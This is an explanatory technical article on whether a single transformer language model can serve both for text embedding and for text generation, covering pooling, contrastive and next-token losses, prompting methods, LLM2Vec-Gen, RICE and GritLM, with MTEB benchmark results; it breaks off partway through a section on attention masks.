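# One language model for both text embedding and text generation: shared representations, switching between the two, and the interpretability evidence

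## How the same hidden states become a prediction or an embedding

A text embedding is a vector, a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, that represents a whole text. Texts on related subjects should get vectors that point in similar directions, so that software can compare vectors to search a document collection, group news stories by event or find duplicate questions. A generative language model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word or word fragment, given the text so far. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Embedding models and generative models now mostly use the transformer, the neural network design behind models such as GPT and Llama, and an embedding model is often a retrained copy of a generative one.

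*ULME* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) observes that modern systems routinely process the same query twice, once with an embedder to find relevant documents and once with a separate generator to write the answer. *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (Muennighoff, Su and colleagues, 2024) introduces GritLM, a single model trained for both jobs. Part of its appeal is that it can cut the number of passes from four to two, because the query and the retrieved document no longer each have to go through two models.

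One transformer may be able to both generate and embed text well. Whether it can, and what has to differ between the two uses if so, depends on the vectors inside the network.

### From tokens to hidden states

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (*PatchLens*, 2026). The model looks up a fixed starting vector for each token in a table. Much of the literature also calls this vector an embedding, but it is different from the embedding of a whole text. A stack of layers then revises the vectors. The vector at one token position after a given layer is a hidden state. The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, which is typical for a mid-sized model.

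Every layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network (also called an MLP) then works on each position separately. For attention, the layer multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ determines how much position $i$ takes from position $j$, and the value is what it takes:

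$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{j'} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{j'}/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad a_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key. A layer runs many such operations in parallel, each with its own matrices; these are the attention heads. The layer adds the combined result to the hidden state that was already there, and the feed-forward network adds its own contribution $m_i$:

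$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + a_i^{(\ell)} + m_i^{(\ell)}$$

So a hidden state is a running total. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularized the view of this total as a "residual stream". Each position has its own stream, which each component reads from and writes to.

The sum over $j$ in the attention formula covers only position $i$ and earlier positions under causal attention, and the whole text under bidirectional attention. For example, a causal model computes the same hidden states for the opening words "the bank of" in "the bank of the river" and "the bank of England", because the word that settles the meaning of "bank" comes later. In a bidirectional model, "river" can change the hidden state at "bank".

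Generators use the causal mask for two reasons. During training, the model predicts the next token at every position at once, and a position that could read the token to its right would copy it. During generation, the mask keeps earlier states unchanged when a token is added, so the program can store their keys and values and compute only the new position. With a bidirectional mask, each new token would change all the earlier states.

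### Two readouts

A readout is the operation that turns hidden states into an output. For prediction, the model takes the final-layer state $h$ at the last position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row $u_y$ for each token $y$ in the vocabulary. Each dot product is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, in the form that *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) uses:

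$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(h \cdot u_y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(h \cdot u_{y'})}$$

Most models also rescale $h$ just before this step, a detail that matters little for the argument.

To get an embedding instead, one drops the unembedding matrix and pools the text's final-layer states into one vector. *A Text is Worth Several Tokens* (Nie, Zhang and Wu, 2024) expresses the common pooling methods as a weighted sum of these states, $e = \sum_j \alpha_j h_j$, where the weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1. Last-token pooling puts all the weight on the final position. Mean pooling weights every position equally. Weighted-mean pooling gives later positions more weight, so the weights in a four-token text are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

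The choice of pooling is tied to the choice of attention mask. Under causal attention, only the last position has access to the whole input, which is the usual argument for last-token pooling. Averaging over all positions would mix in states like the one at "bank", computed before the river was mentioned. One remedy is to change the mask. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) describes a family of embedders that start from causal generators, switch to bidirectional attention and then average the states. Another remedy is to average over text the model generates, since every generated token has access to the entire prompt even under a causal mask. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that the average state over the model's continuation makes a better embedding than the states of the prompt.

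When each text has one vector, the standard measure of similarity between two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors $a$ and $b$, $\cos(a,b) = a \cdot b / (\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert)$. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

### What the two training losses reward

Generators learn from the next-token loss. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

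$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The loss falls as the model gives more probability to the token that came next. When developers fine-tune on instructions and answers, they usually count only the answer's tokens. The loss rewards hidden states that depend on position. The vector at position 5 has to favour token 6, the vector at position 6 has to favour token 7, and the two vectors may have little in common. No term in the loss compares one text with another.

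Embedders learn from a contrastive loss, usually the one known as InfoNCE. A training batch holds $M$ pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Write $e_i$ for the embedding of the first text in pair $i$ and $d_i$ for that of its partner:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log \frac{\exp(\cos(e_i, d_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \exp(\cos(e_i, d_j)/\tau)}$$

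The partners of all the other texts in the batch serve as wrong answers, so a bigger batch makes the task harder. GritLM's 7-billion-parameter version was trained on batches of 2,048. Developers often add "hard negatives", texts on the same topic that don't answer the question. When there are no labelled pairs, they can use two slightly altered versions of the same text as a pair. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity count. Liu and colleagues set it to 0.05, which makes a candidate about 7 times as likely as another whose cosine similarity is 0.1 lower. Shen and Macdonald (2026) set it to 0.02 in *GEM*, which makes the same candidate about 150 times as likely.

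The next-token loss and InfoNCE have nearly the same formula. Both take dot products, apply a softmax and reward the right answer, but they compare that answer with different alternatives. The next-token loss uses the rows of the unembedding matrix, which are the same for every text. InfoNCE uses the embeddings of other texts, so every embedding has to be placed sensibly relative to all the others. Developers who want both skills in one model can train it on a weighted sum of the two losses, though that alone doesn't establish whether the same hidden state can satisfy both.

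### An example with three numbers

In a toy example, the hidden state has three numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens. The unembedding rows are (1, 0, 0) for "the", (0, 6, 0) for "cat" and (0, 0, 6) for "tax". A text about pets ends in the state (10, 2, 0), a text about public finance ends in (10, 0, 2), and a second text about pets ends in (10, 6, 0).

| Final state | Scores for "the", "cat", "tax" | Most likely next token | Cosine with the first text |
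|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 0) | 10, 12, 0 | "cat", 88% | 1 |
| (10, 0, 2) | 10, 0, 12 | "tax", 88% | 0.96 |
| (10, 6, 0) | 10, 36, 0 | "cat", almost 100% | 0.94 |

These hidden states work fine for prediction. The first two texts get different next tokens, and "the" keeps a reasonable 12% in both cases. But the same hidden states make poor embeddings. The cosine between the pet text and the finance text is 100/104, or 0.96, because the 10 they share outweighs the 2 that distinguishes them. The second pet text is *less* similar to the first (0.94) than the finance text is, so a search engine that ranked by cosine would return the wrong document.

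Yet the second and third numbers in those vectors contain everything needed to separate pets from finance. The bad geometry comes from an arbitrary choice of scale. If we change the first number in every state from 10 to 1, and the row for "the" from (1, 0, 0) to (10, 0, 0), every score in the table stays the same, and so does the next-token loss. But the cosine between the first pet text and the finance text drops to 0.2, while the cosine between the two pet texts is 0.96. Training on next-token loss therefore gives no particular reason to expect the version with the better geometry.

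The example shows only that one state can serve both readouts in principle. It has three dimensions for three tokens, while a model with 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of a hundred thousand has far less room per token. A trained model also can't be rescaled as freely.

Researchers call this crowding of vectors into a narrow cone "anisotropy". *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) measures it in two ways, by the average cosine between random pairs of vectors and by the length of the average vector divided by the average vector length. Both measures are near 0 when vectors spread evenly in all directions and near 1 when they form a tight cone. For the first two states in the table, they are 0.96 and 0.99.

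Real models are not much better than the toy example. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found that the cosine between random words in GPT-2 averages roughly 0.6 in layers 2 through 8 and climbs to almost 1 in the last layer, which is the layer people normally pool. Random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2, rarely have a cosine above 0.1 or below -0.1. The first number in the toy example also has a counterpart in real models. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a handful of "rogue" dimensions dominates the cosine between any two tokens. The origin of the shared direction is disputed, but *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) argues that it comes from self-attention itself.

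### Tools for looking inside, and a benchmark

Four terms from interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, come up constantly in this debate.

A *probe* is a small model, often a linear classifier, that researchers train to predict some property of a text from a frozen language model's hidden states. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain information about that property in an accessible form, though the language model may not use it.

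The *logit lens* applies the unembedding matrix to a hidden state from a middle layer to see which tokens already score highest. *What do your logits know?* (2026) credits the method to a 2020 post by nostalgebraist. The tuned lens refines it by first passing the state through a small learned map, because middle layers use slightly different coordinates from the final layer.

*Activation patching* means running a model on one input, replacing one internal activation with its value from a run on another input, and measuring how the output changes. Because patching changes the model's computation, it can show that the model uses an activation, whereas a probe or a lens can only show what the activation contains.

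A *circuit* is a set of attention heads and feed-forward units that carry out a task together. Researchers look for one by patching many components in turn and keeping those whose replacement changes the behaviour, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains.

Researchers usually measure embedding quality with the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). *MTEB* (Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues, 2022) covers 58 datasets across eight types of task, including retrieval, clustering, classification and semantic similarity. The main English score, averaged over 56 datasets, is an odd average because it mixes ranking scores for retrieval with accuracy for classification and rank correlations for similarity.

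The mixture is informative because the tasks use the embedding differently. Retrieval ranks documents by raw cosine. Classification trains a logistic regression on the embeddings, which is effectively a probe and can learn to ignore a large shared component. GloVe is an old table of word vectors that ignore context, and BERT is a bidirectional transformer trained to fill in blanked-out words. With plain averaging and no contrastive training, BERT scores higher than GloVe on classification (61.7 to 57.3) but much lower on retrieval (10.6 to 21.6). Mistral 7B, a much larger causal generator, shows the same pattern in tests by Muennighoff, Su and colleagues, with 63.5 on classification and 13.2 on retrieval. We would expect this pattern if the embeddings contained the information but had the wrong geometry for ranking by cosine. The evidence is weak, since classification and retrieval also differ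 in difficulty and in what information they need from a text. But it does suggest that the causal mask is not the whole problem, because BERT has no such mask.

Scores from different versions of MTEB are not comparable. *MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) cut the English benchmark to 41 tasks and left out datasets that many embedding models train on, such as MS MARCO. Across the models tested, the old and new rankings agree fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but several small English models that had trained on the dropped data did worse on the new version. The original is now called "MTEB(eng, v1)" and the replacement "MTEB(eng, v2)". The multilingual benchmark, which has more than 130 tasks, also has two versions. Even within one version, some reported scores are averages over tasks and others are averages over task types. In English v2, the only summarization task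 counts for 1/41 of the task average and 1/7 of the task-type average.

### Three views and what divides them

On one view, a generator's hidden states already contain what an embedding needs, because the generator has to work out what a text is about in order to continue it. The remaining work is to read that information out. *LLM2Vec-Gen* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2026) freezes the pretrained transformer and appends ten soft tokens to the input, which are trained vectors that enter the model as if they were words. It then passes the resulting states through two small projection networks and averages them. *One Model Is Enough* (2026) starts from the states that a chat agent already computes while writing a search query, which systems usually discard. LLM2Vec-Gen's target vectors come from a separate embedder that did have contrastive training, so its result may owe something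 to that teacher as well as to the frozen generator.

Others hold that a model with shared weights needs a separate mode for each task. GritLM is the original example. It uses bidirectional attention and mean pooling for embedding, and causal attention and the unembedding matrix for generation. An instruction in the input indicates the task, and training applies both losses to the same weights. Muennighoff, Su and colleagues treat it as established that the hidden states of ordinary generators make poor embeddings, and they report that joint training doesn't reduce performance on either task.

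The newest position is that one causal pass can yield both a prediction and an embedding. Liu and colleagues object that GritLM computes its embeddings separately from its text, so the two skills share only weights. They also reject plain last-token pooling, because the last state of a question must already predict the first word of the answer, a conflict they call a "representational collision". Their model therefore inserts four trained tokens between question and answer and takes the embedding from them. Shen and Macdonald's model first writes out its reasoning about what the user wants, then takes the embedding from one additional token appended to that text. Both teams train the backbone on both the embedding and generation losses, unlike BehnamGhader and colleagues, who also use added tokens.

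The disagreement comes down to four questions, and the answers need not all favour the same camp.

- Is the information an embedding needs already present in a generator that has had no embedding training? If a frozen backbone gets most of the way, contrastive training mainly rearranges what was there.
- Can one hidden state serve both readouts? The rescaled toy model says yes in principle, and the collision argument says that in practice it is better not to try.
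- How small can the switch be? The switch is whatever differs between the two uses: a mask, an instruction, a few soft tokens, or a LoRA adapter, which is a trained low-rank addition to frozen weight matrices that one can turn off again. If a few thousand trained numbers are enough, the two skills must lie close together in the model.
- Do the two uses run on the same internal machinery? Shared weights do not guarantee it, since the same matrices can host one circuit that is active when the model writes and another that is active when it embeds.

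## The view that a generator's hidden states already contain the embedding

A chat model asked to sum up a news story in one word usually gives a decent answer. The gist of the story must therefore be somewhere in its hidden states, in a form that the unembedding matrix can turn into scores. People who think the embedding is already there start from this observation. They argue that plain pooling works badly because it collects states that serve another purpose. The last state of an ordinary sentence is used to predict the next token, which is often "The" or a line break, and each earlier state is computed from only part of the text. They therefore propose arranging the input so that the state used as the embedding must contain the gist.

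### Asking for one word

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Sentence Embeddings with Large Language Models*, do this with a method they call PromptEOL, for "explicit one-word limitation". It wraps the text in a fixed template, so the input for a sentence about a jockey is:

*This sentence: "A jockey riding a horse." means in one word: "*

The model runs over this input once and generates nothing. The embedding is the final-layer state at the last position, the opening quotation mark.

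The state at that position can draw on the whole text, and the prompt's wording calls for a next word that sums up the sentence. The state must therefore give good summaries high scores and bad ones low scores. For the jockey sentence the top word is "Equestrian", but the state ranks the entire vocabulary, and words like "horse" and "racing" presumably score well too. Two sentences with the same meaning should produce similar rankings and therefore similar states, at least in the directions that the unembedding matrix uses. Liu and colleagues describe a conflict between predicting the next word and representing the text, but this conflict mostly disappears if the next word is itself a summary.

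Small details of the template matter. Without "in one word", the top-scoring word becomes something like "The", because the model is starting a longer explanation. The colon and quotation mark keep the model from predicting punctuation. Jiang and colleagues took the one-word idea from an accidental finding with BERT, where a similar template ends in a blank followed by a full stop. When they deleted the full stop, the rank correlation between BERT's cosines and human similarity ratings fell from 73.44 to 33.89 (out of 100). They conclude that the full stop had been forcing BERT to fit the meaning into one word. A simpler explanation is that BERT, with no full stop after the blank, predicts a full stop for the blank itself. *Simple Techniques for Enhancing Sentence Embeddings in Generative Language Models* (2024) reports that the one-word idea doesn't always hold for BERT-type models, and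 that it mainly benefits generators used without fine-tuning.

The benefit is large for those generators. On seven standard sets of sentence pairs rated for similarity, averaged BERT states score 52.6, while PromptEOL scores 73.2 with a 1.3-billion-parameter version of OPT, an open family of generators. When Jiang and colleagues added one worked example to the prompt (a sentence and its one-word summary), the 6.7-billion version scored 79.1. SimCSE, a BERT model trained contrastively to match two slightly different encodings of the same sentence, scores 76.3. "Without training" is not quite accurate here, since they picked the example from 300 candidates by its score on labelled data. A much bigger generator did not help, as the 66-billion version scored 78.2.

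They also fitted a logistic regression to the embeddings for seven classification tasks, which is effectively a probe. The largest LLaMA model, prompted but not fine-tuned, averaged 92.1, compared with 91.6 for a 4.8-billion-parameter encoder with contrastive fine-tuning. This result strongly supports the view, although the tasks are fairly easy, since averaged BERT states already score 84.9.

### Reading the text twice

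PromptEOL changes the role of the last position, but that position still draws on earlier states, each of which the model computed without the words that follow it.

*Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two sentences, "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" and "She loves summer for the warm evenings". As with "the bank of", the states for the shared opening are identical in both, so averaging over all positions makes the sentences look more alike than they are. The paper's method, Echo, puts the text into the prompt twice, with an instruction such as "rewrite the sentence" before the first copy, and averages only the second copy's states. The mask is still causal, but every position in the second copy comes after the whole of the first, so the second copy's state for "She" can reflect the heat or the warm evenings.

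Springer and colleagues tested whether Mistral 7B, which had not been trained to make embeddings, uses later words when a position has access to them. GPT-4 wrote sets of three sentences with the same opening: a query, a sentence whose ending paraphrased the query's, and a sentence whose ending meant something else. The team averaged the hidden states of only the opening words. On a single reading, this average is the same for all three sentences by construction. When the model read each sentence twice, the average from the second reading was typically closer to the query's if the endings had the same meaning. So the model's states for earlier words do include information about later ones when the input is repeated.

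On a subset of MTEB tasks, Echo scored 55.07 with Mistral 7B, against 45.88 for averaging the hidden states from a single reading. The one-word prompt, a quite different method, scored almost the same as Echo, at 54.96. The last hidden state of the plain text scored only 32.52. In a synthetic test, adding one random token to the end of each sentence was enough to spoil this last-state method. Echo's drawback is that it doubles the input length.

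*ReverseEOL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) supplies the missing context by running PromptEOL twice, once on the normal text and once on the text with its words in reverse order ("cat a chasing is dog little The"), and averaging the two embeddings. The second prompt tells the model that the sentence is reversed. In the reversed copy, each word comes after the words that originally followed it. With LLaMA-2-7B, this raised the average over 32 MTEB datasets from 44.57 to 49.91, and retrieval from 26.92 to 34.15. Averaging two prompts that both use the normal order helped little, and in one case scored below the better prompt alone, so the gain isn't just an effect of averaging. The causal mask therefore does make the embeddings worse, even if much of the loss can be recovered with the model frozen.

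Contrastive training removes most of these differences. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on the same data with and without repetition, Echo's lead fell from about 9 points to 0.7. Prompts and training seem to be partial substitutes. We would expect this if the hidden states already contain the embedding, but also under the rival idea that training builds whatever is needed regardless of the prompt.

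### Embedding the likely answer

The methods so far embed the input. LLM2Vec-Gen, BehnamGhader and colleagues' system with a frozen backbone and ten added tokens, embeds what the model would probably reply. The query "where do polar bears live" should have an embedding close to that of a passage about Arctic sea ice, even though the two share few words. An older method called HyDE gets this effect by generating hypothetical answers to each query and embedding those. LLM2Vec-Gen needs only a single pass because its ten added tokens learn to represent the answer.

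Training goes as follows.

1. The team takes 160,000 questions from Tulu, an instruction-following dataset, ignores the answers that come with them and has the model write its own.
2. A teacher embeds each answer. The teacher is LLM2Vec, a copy of the same language model that the group turned into an embedder by removing the causal mask, training it to fill in masked words and then applying SimCSE. It has seen no labelled pairs.
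3. The frozen model reads each question followed by the ten soft tokens, whose projected and averaged states form the embedding.
4. Two losses update the soft tokens and the projections, and nothing else.

Write $r$ for the model's answer to question $q$, $t(r)$ for the teacher's embedding of that answer, $\hat e(q)$ for the new embedding and $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$ for the projected states. The losses are

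$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \lVert t(r) - \hat e(q) \rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} = -\sum_{j} \log p(r_j \mid z_1, \dots, z_{10}, r_1, \dots, r_{j-1})$$

The alignment loss pulls the question's embedding towards the teacher's embedding of the answer. For the reconstruction loss, the ten projected vectors replace the question in the frozen model's input, and the model has to reproduce its answer from them. Documents are processed the same way, but with an instruction to summarize, so a question's vector represents an answer and a document's vector represents its summary.

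For the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, this totals 13 million trained parameters. Without the ten tokens, the model generates text exactly as it did before.

BehnamGhader and colleagues give these scores for Qwen3-8B on MTEB(eng, v2):

| Method | Backbone | Average | Retrieval | Clustering | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | frozen | 41.8 | 6.8 | 37.2 | 53.9 |
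| LLM2Vec, unsupervised (the teacher) | retrained, bidirectional | 56.8 | 42.7 | 40.6 | 72.6 |
| LLM2Vec-Gen | frozen | 61.9 | 43.3 | 49.8 | 79.7 |
| LLM2Vec, supervised | retrained, bidirectional | 65.7 | 55.2 | 48.4 | 82.0 |

LLM2Vec-Gen closes slightly more than half of the performance gap between the unsupervised and supervised versions of LLM2Vec. Most of its gain over the teacher is in clustering and similarity, where many differently worded inputs should get nearly the same vector. It gains almost nothing in retrieval. The overall gain also depends on the model, and is only 1.1 points with Llama 3.1 8B.

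Two further benchmarks test whether the embedding picks up abilities that show in the model's answers. One is BRIGHT, where recognizing the documents relevant to a query takes some reasoning. LLM2Vec-Gen beats its teacher there by 0.8 points with the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 and by 5.3 points with the 8-billion one (20.2 against 14.9). The teacher gets slightly worse between 4 and 8 billion parameters. LLM2Vec-Gen's embedding improves as the generator does, as it should if it draws on what the generator can work out.

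The safety result is harder to interpret. AdvBench-IR measures how often a harmful request retrieves matching harmful passages among the top five results, and LLM2Vec-Gen lowers that rate from 54.2% to 45.0% with Qwen3-8B. The proposed explanation is that the vector encodes the model's refusal. The embeddings of different harmful requests don't all collapse into one point, though. Their average cosine similarity is 0.668, compared with 0.613 when the instruction is to repeat the request. But training on answers written by the smallest Qwen3 model produced an embedder that was less safe than the LLM2Vec baseline, so at least part of the safety improvement comes from the training answers rather than the frozen weights.

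### Turning the embeddings back into text

Because of the reconstruction loss, the model can generate text from an embedding's ten vectors. GPT-4.1 mini judged 81% to 83% of the decoded texts to be valid continuations of the query, depending on the dataset. BehnamGhader and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the final states of the ten tokens. For the polar bear question, the lens gives "Arctic", "snow" and "ice". For a request for a video tutorial on committing fraud, it gives "illegal" and "laws". None of these words are in the inputs, which fits the claim that the vectors encode a reply. This evidence is only suggestive, because the team chose the meaningful words from the top five for each token.

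The decoded text can be a valid continuation and still be wrong. When asked for the fight song of the university in Lawrence, Kansas, the plain Qwen3-4B model at least identifies the University of Kansas, but the embedding from the same model decodes into a passage about the University of Florida's mascot. A question about the television version of the film *Snatch* decodes into a sentence about *Doctor Who*. In both cases, the vector kept the general subject but lost the specific university or show. Search often depends on such specifics, and BehnamGhader and colleagues connect these errors to the 4-billion-parameter model's retrieval score, which is 1.3 points below its teacher's.

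The ablations suggest that readability and embedding quality depend on different losses. On a ten-task subset of MTEB, the full method scores 67.9 with Qwen3-4B. Without the reconstruction loss it still scores 67.5, but almost none of the decoded texts make sense ("what is artificial intelligence" turns into a puzzle about pairs of numbers). So readable decoded text is not evidence that the embedding was already in the model's own language, because training made it readable. With the reconstruction loss alone, the score drops to 43.1. Vectors trained only to hold the answer make poor embeddings, as the three-dimensional toy example would suggest. This is a problem for a strong form of the view, since the good geometry comes from the alignment loss, which trains the model to imitate a teacher.

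### How much was there before training

The most obvious objection is that methods with no training still score badly. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PromptEmbedder*, tested several of them on MTEB(eng, v2) with Qwen2.5-7B. The plain last state averages 32.65, PromptEOL averages 50.04, and the same frozen backbone with trained soft tokens averages 63.89. PromptEOL, which changes only the prompt's wording, therefore achieves a little over half of the improvement that trained soft tokens achieve over the plain last state. In retrieval, where the three scores are 7.40, 24.48 and 47.88, it achieves about two-fifths.

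Defenders of the view can answer that low scores may come from poor methods of extracting the embedding. The ranking of methods changes between tests, which supports them. Echo is 10 points behind PromptEOL in Tsai and colleagues' test, but almost 3 points ahead of it on LLaMA-2-7B in Lin and colleagues'. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) also provide evidence that common words obscure the content. In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, they raised the average scores of both methods on every model they tried by applying a fixed linear filter computed from the unembedding matrix.

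*Effective Dense Retrieval using Only In-Context Examples* (Jedidi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) provides the best support for this view. Its method, RICE, puts ten examples in the prompt, each made of a query, a document and a single word that the model chose for the document. It then prompts the model for a word for the new text and uses the last hidden state as the embedding, much as PromptEOL does. On ten retrieval datasets with Qwen3-8B, the share of relevant documents among the first hundred results averaged 0.539, compared with 0.542 for LLM2Vec-Gen on the same backbone. With the slightly newer Qwen3.5-9B, RICE reached 0.558.

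The examples don't have to pair queries with the right documents to help. On NFCorpus, a biomedical collection, correct pairs scored 0.343 and random pairs of queries and documents from the same collection scored 0.346. Correct pairs from a different collection scored 0.312, hardly better than the 0.305 with no examples. Shuffling the one-word answers made little difference. The model can't learn from random pairs which documents answer which queries. It apparently can do that matching already and only needs examples of the kind of language the collection uses.

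The measure is lenient, though, because it doesn't depend on the order of the first hundred results. BM25, an old keyword-matching formula, scores 0.504. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which started from the same backbone and was trained for retrieval at large scale, scores 0.645.

The second objection is that someone had to retrain a copy of the backbone to make the teacher that the frozen model imitates. The choice of teacher also affects the results, and using one built from Llama lowers the ten-task score from 67.9 to 64.4. BehnamGhader and colleagues reply that the teacher's training only pushes random texts apart and largely preserves the model's own geometry. They also point out that the student's average score is higher than the teacher's in every model family they tested. In retrieval, however, the 8-billion-parameter student is within a point of its teacher, so the teacher probably supplies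 most of that skill. RICE is a better reply to the objection because it gets about the same retrieval results without a teacher.

BehnamGhader and colleagues also propose, but leave for future work, a version without an external teacher. The frozen model would embed its own answer using a summarizing prompt, and the ten tokens would learn to predict that embedding. This would test the view much more cleanly than their current results do.

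A third worry, familiar from probing, is that a trained readout can create the structure it is meant to detect, and 13 million parameters leave a lot of room for that. Most of them are in the projections, however, and 13 million is roughly the size of two square matrices as wide as the model. A matrix can stretch and rotate a space, as in the toy example, but it can't compute a text's meaning. The frozen layers do real computation at the positions of the ten tokens, but those tokens come after the question and the mask is causal, so they can't change the question's own states. Any information they carry about the question comes from states that the generator computes anyway. Letting the backbone change also adds very little. A small LoRA adapter raises the ten-task score from 67.9 to 68.3, and a larger one lowers it to 67.6. If training were mostly building new features, the extra parameters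 should have helped more.

The remaining gap to supervised embedders is 3.8 points on average for Qwen3-8B and almost 12 in retrieval. A supervised teacher narrows it only partly, with the frozen student averaging 63.8 against the teacher's 65.7. BehnamGhader and colleagues attribute this to labels, which teach a supervised embedder which passages count as relevant in its training data rather than what the passages say. On this reading, the generator lacks a convention about relevance more than it lacks information about the text. Their student scored slightly above the supervised teacher, at 66.0, once they added labelled pairs and let a LoRA adapter change the backbone. But Tsai and colleagues brought a frozen Qwen2.5-7B to within 0.3 points of a LoRA-tuned one by training soft tokens directly on labelled pairs, which suggests that the shortfall has more to do with learning from a teacher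 than with the frozen weights.

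## The view that shared weights need separate modes

LLM2Vec-Gen and RICE keep the generator's weights fixed and try to improve how its hidden states are read. Other researchers think the computation must also change, and that one set of weights can learn both embedding and generation as long as the model runs in a different mode for each. A mode is a fixed combination of attention mask, input format, readout and any active adapter.

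This view combines two claims. The first, that separate modes let a single model do both embedding and generation without losing quality, has much better support than the second, that a model without them would do noticeably worse.

### GritLM: one set of weights, two modes

The founding example is GritLM, whose paper came out in 2024 and appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on two kinds of data at once, combining each batch of 2,048 text pairs with 256 instructions and their answers.

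In embedding mode, the input consists of an instruction, a marker that indicates an embedding task, and the text, in that order. The instruction ideally names the subject area, the purpose and the unit of text, so the same abstract can get one embedding for sorting papers by field and another for finding papers with related results. GritLM applies bidirectional attention to the whole input but averages only the text's final-layer states. The instruction still affects the embedding because the text's tokens attend to it. In search tasks, only the query gets an instruction, so the same stored document embeddings can be used for many purposes.

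In generation mode, the model works like an ordinary chat model, with a causal mask and the unembedding matrix. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses. The team chose the weights so that the contrastive loss counts for more at the start, because Mistral was pretrained to predict tokens but not to embed text. The contrastive loss falls very quickly, and both losses stay near 1 for most of training.

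To see how much combining the losses hurts performance, the team also trained two control models with the same setup but only one of the losses each.

| Fine-tuned on | MTEB average (original version) | Retrieval | Generation average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 66.8 | 57.4 | 55.5 |
| Embedding only | 66.8 | 57.5 | 7.6 |
| Generation only | 41.2 | 13.7 | 55.2 |

The joint model matches each control on that control's own task. It scores higher than the generation control on school mathematics (57.5 against 52.0) and lower on writing code (32.8 against 34.5), but there is no sign of general damage.

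Generation training alone barely improved the embeddings, which score 40.5 in the original Mistral 7B. Embedding training alone ruined generation. When the team put the unembedding matrix back on the embedding-only model, it got 23.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing gets 25% and the original Mistral gets 60.1%. So contrastive training by itself changes the hidden states in ways that stop the unembedding matrix from turning them into useful predictions. The two jobs are still compatible, since the joint model shows that some weights do both, but the contrastive loss doesn't steer training toward those weights without the generation loss.

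Training on generation seems to harm embedding less than the reverse. After the joint training, Muennighoff and colleagues tuned GritLM further on human preferences between answers, with no embedding data. The generation average rose from 55.5 to 57.4, and the embedding average fell by only 0.1. This stage was short, so it is weak evidence of what a longer one would do.

The "no loss" result compares three models trained for the same number of steps, but each step of joint training includes a forward and backward pass on both kinds of data. Training the joint model therefore takes roughly as much compute as training the two controls together. Muennighoff and colleagues think this is worthwhile because fine-tuning takes little compute compared with pretraining. Still, an embedding-only model trained with the same total compute might have outperformed the joint model.

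Early results also suggested that generation training helps embeddings. With an older embedding dataset, the joint model scored 64.0 and the embedding-only model 61.8. The lead disappeared when the team switched to a dataset with better hard negatives and more varied tasks, perhaps because the generative data had been making up for weak embedding data.

A side experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues bears on the view that the embedding is already there. Before fine-tuning, the older generator GPT-J 6B makes better embeddings than Mistral 7B (45.2 against 40.5, with weighted-mean pooling), but after a short round of joint training Mistral's are better (54.6 against 51.9). They conclude that a model's skill at generation predicts its eventual embedding quality better than its initial embeddings do. But they tried only three models, and the third, Llama 2 7B, doesn't fit, because it generates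 better than GPT-J but ended up with worse embeddings (48.2). It is safer to conclude that a model's pooled states before fine-tuning are a poor guide to how good its embeddings can become, which people who think the embedding is already there would readily accept.

### How much the mask contributes

The most obvious difference between GritLM's modes is the attention mask, and the team tested how much it matters. They ran these tests earlier in the project, so the scores are lower than the final ones.

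| Attention when embedding | Pooling | MTEB average | Generation average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | last token | 61.2 | 53.0 |
| Causal | weighted mean | 62.8 | 52.8 |
| Bidirectional | mean | 64.0 | 52.9 |

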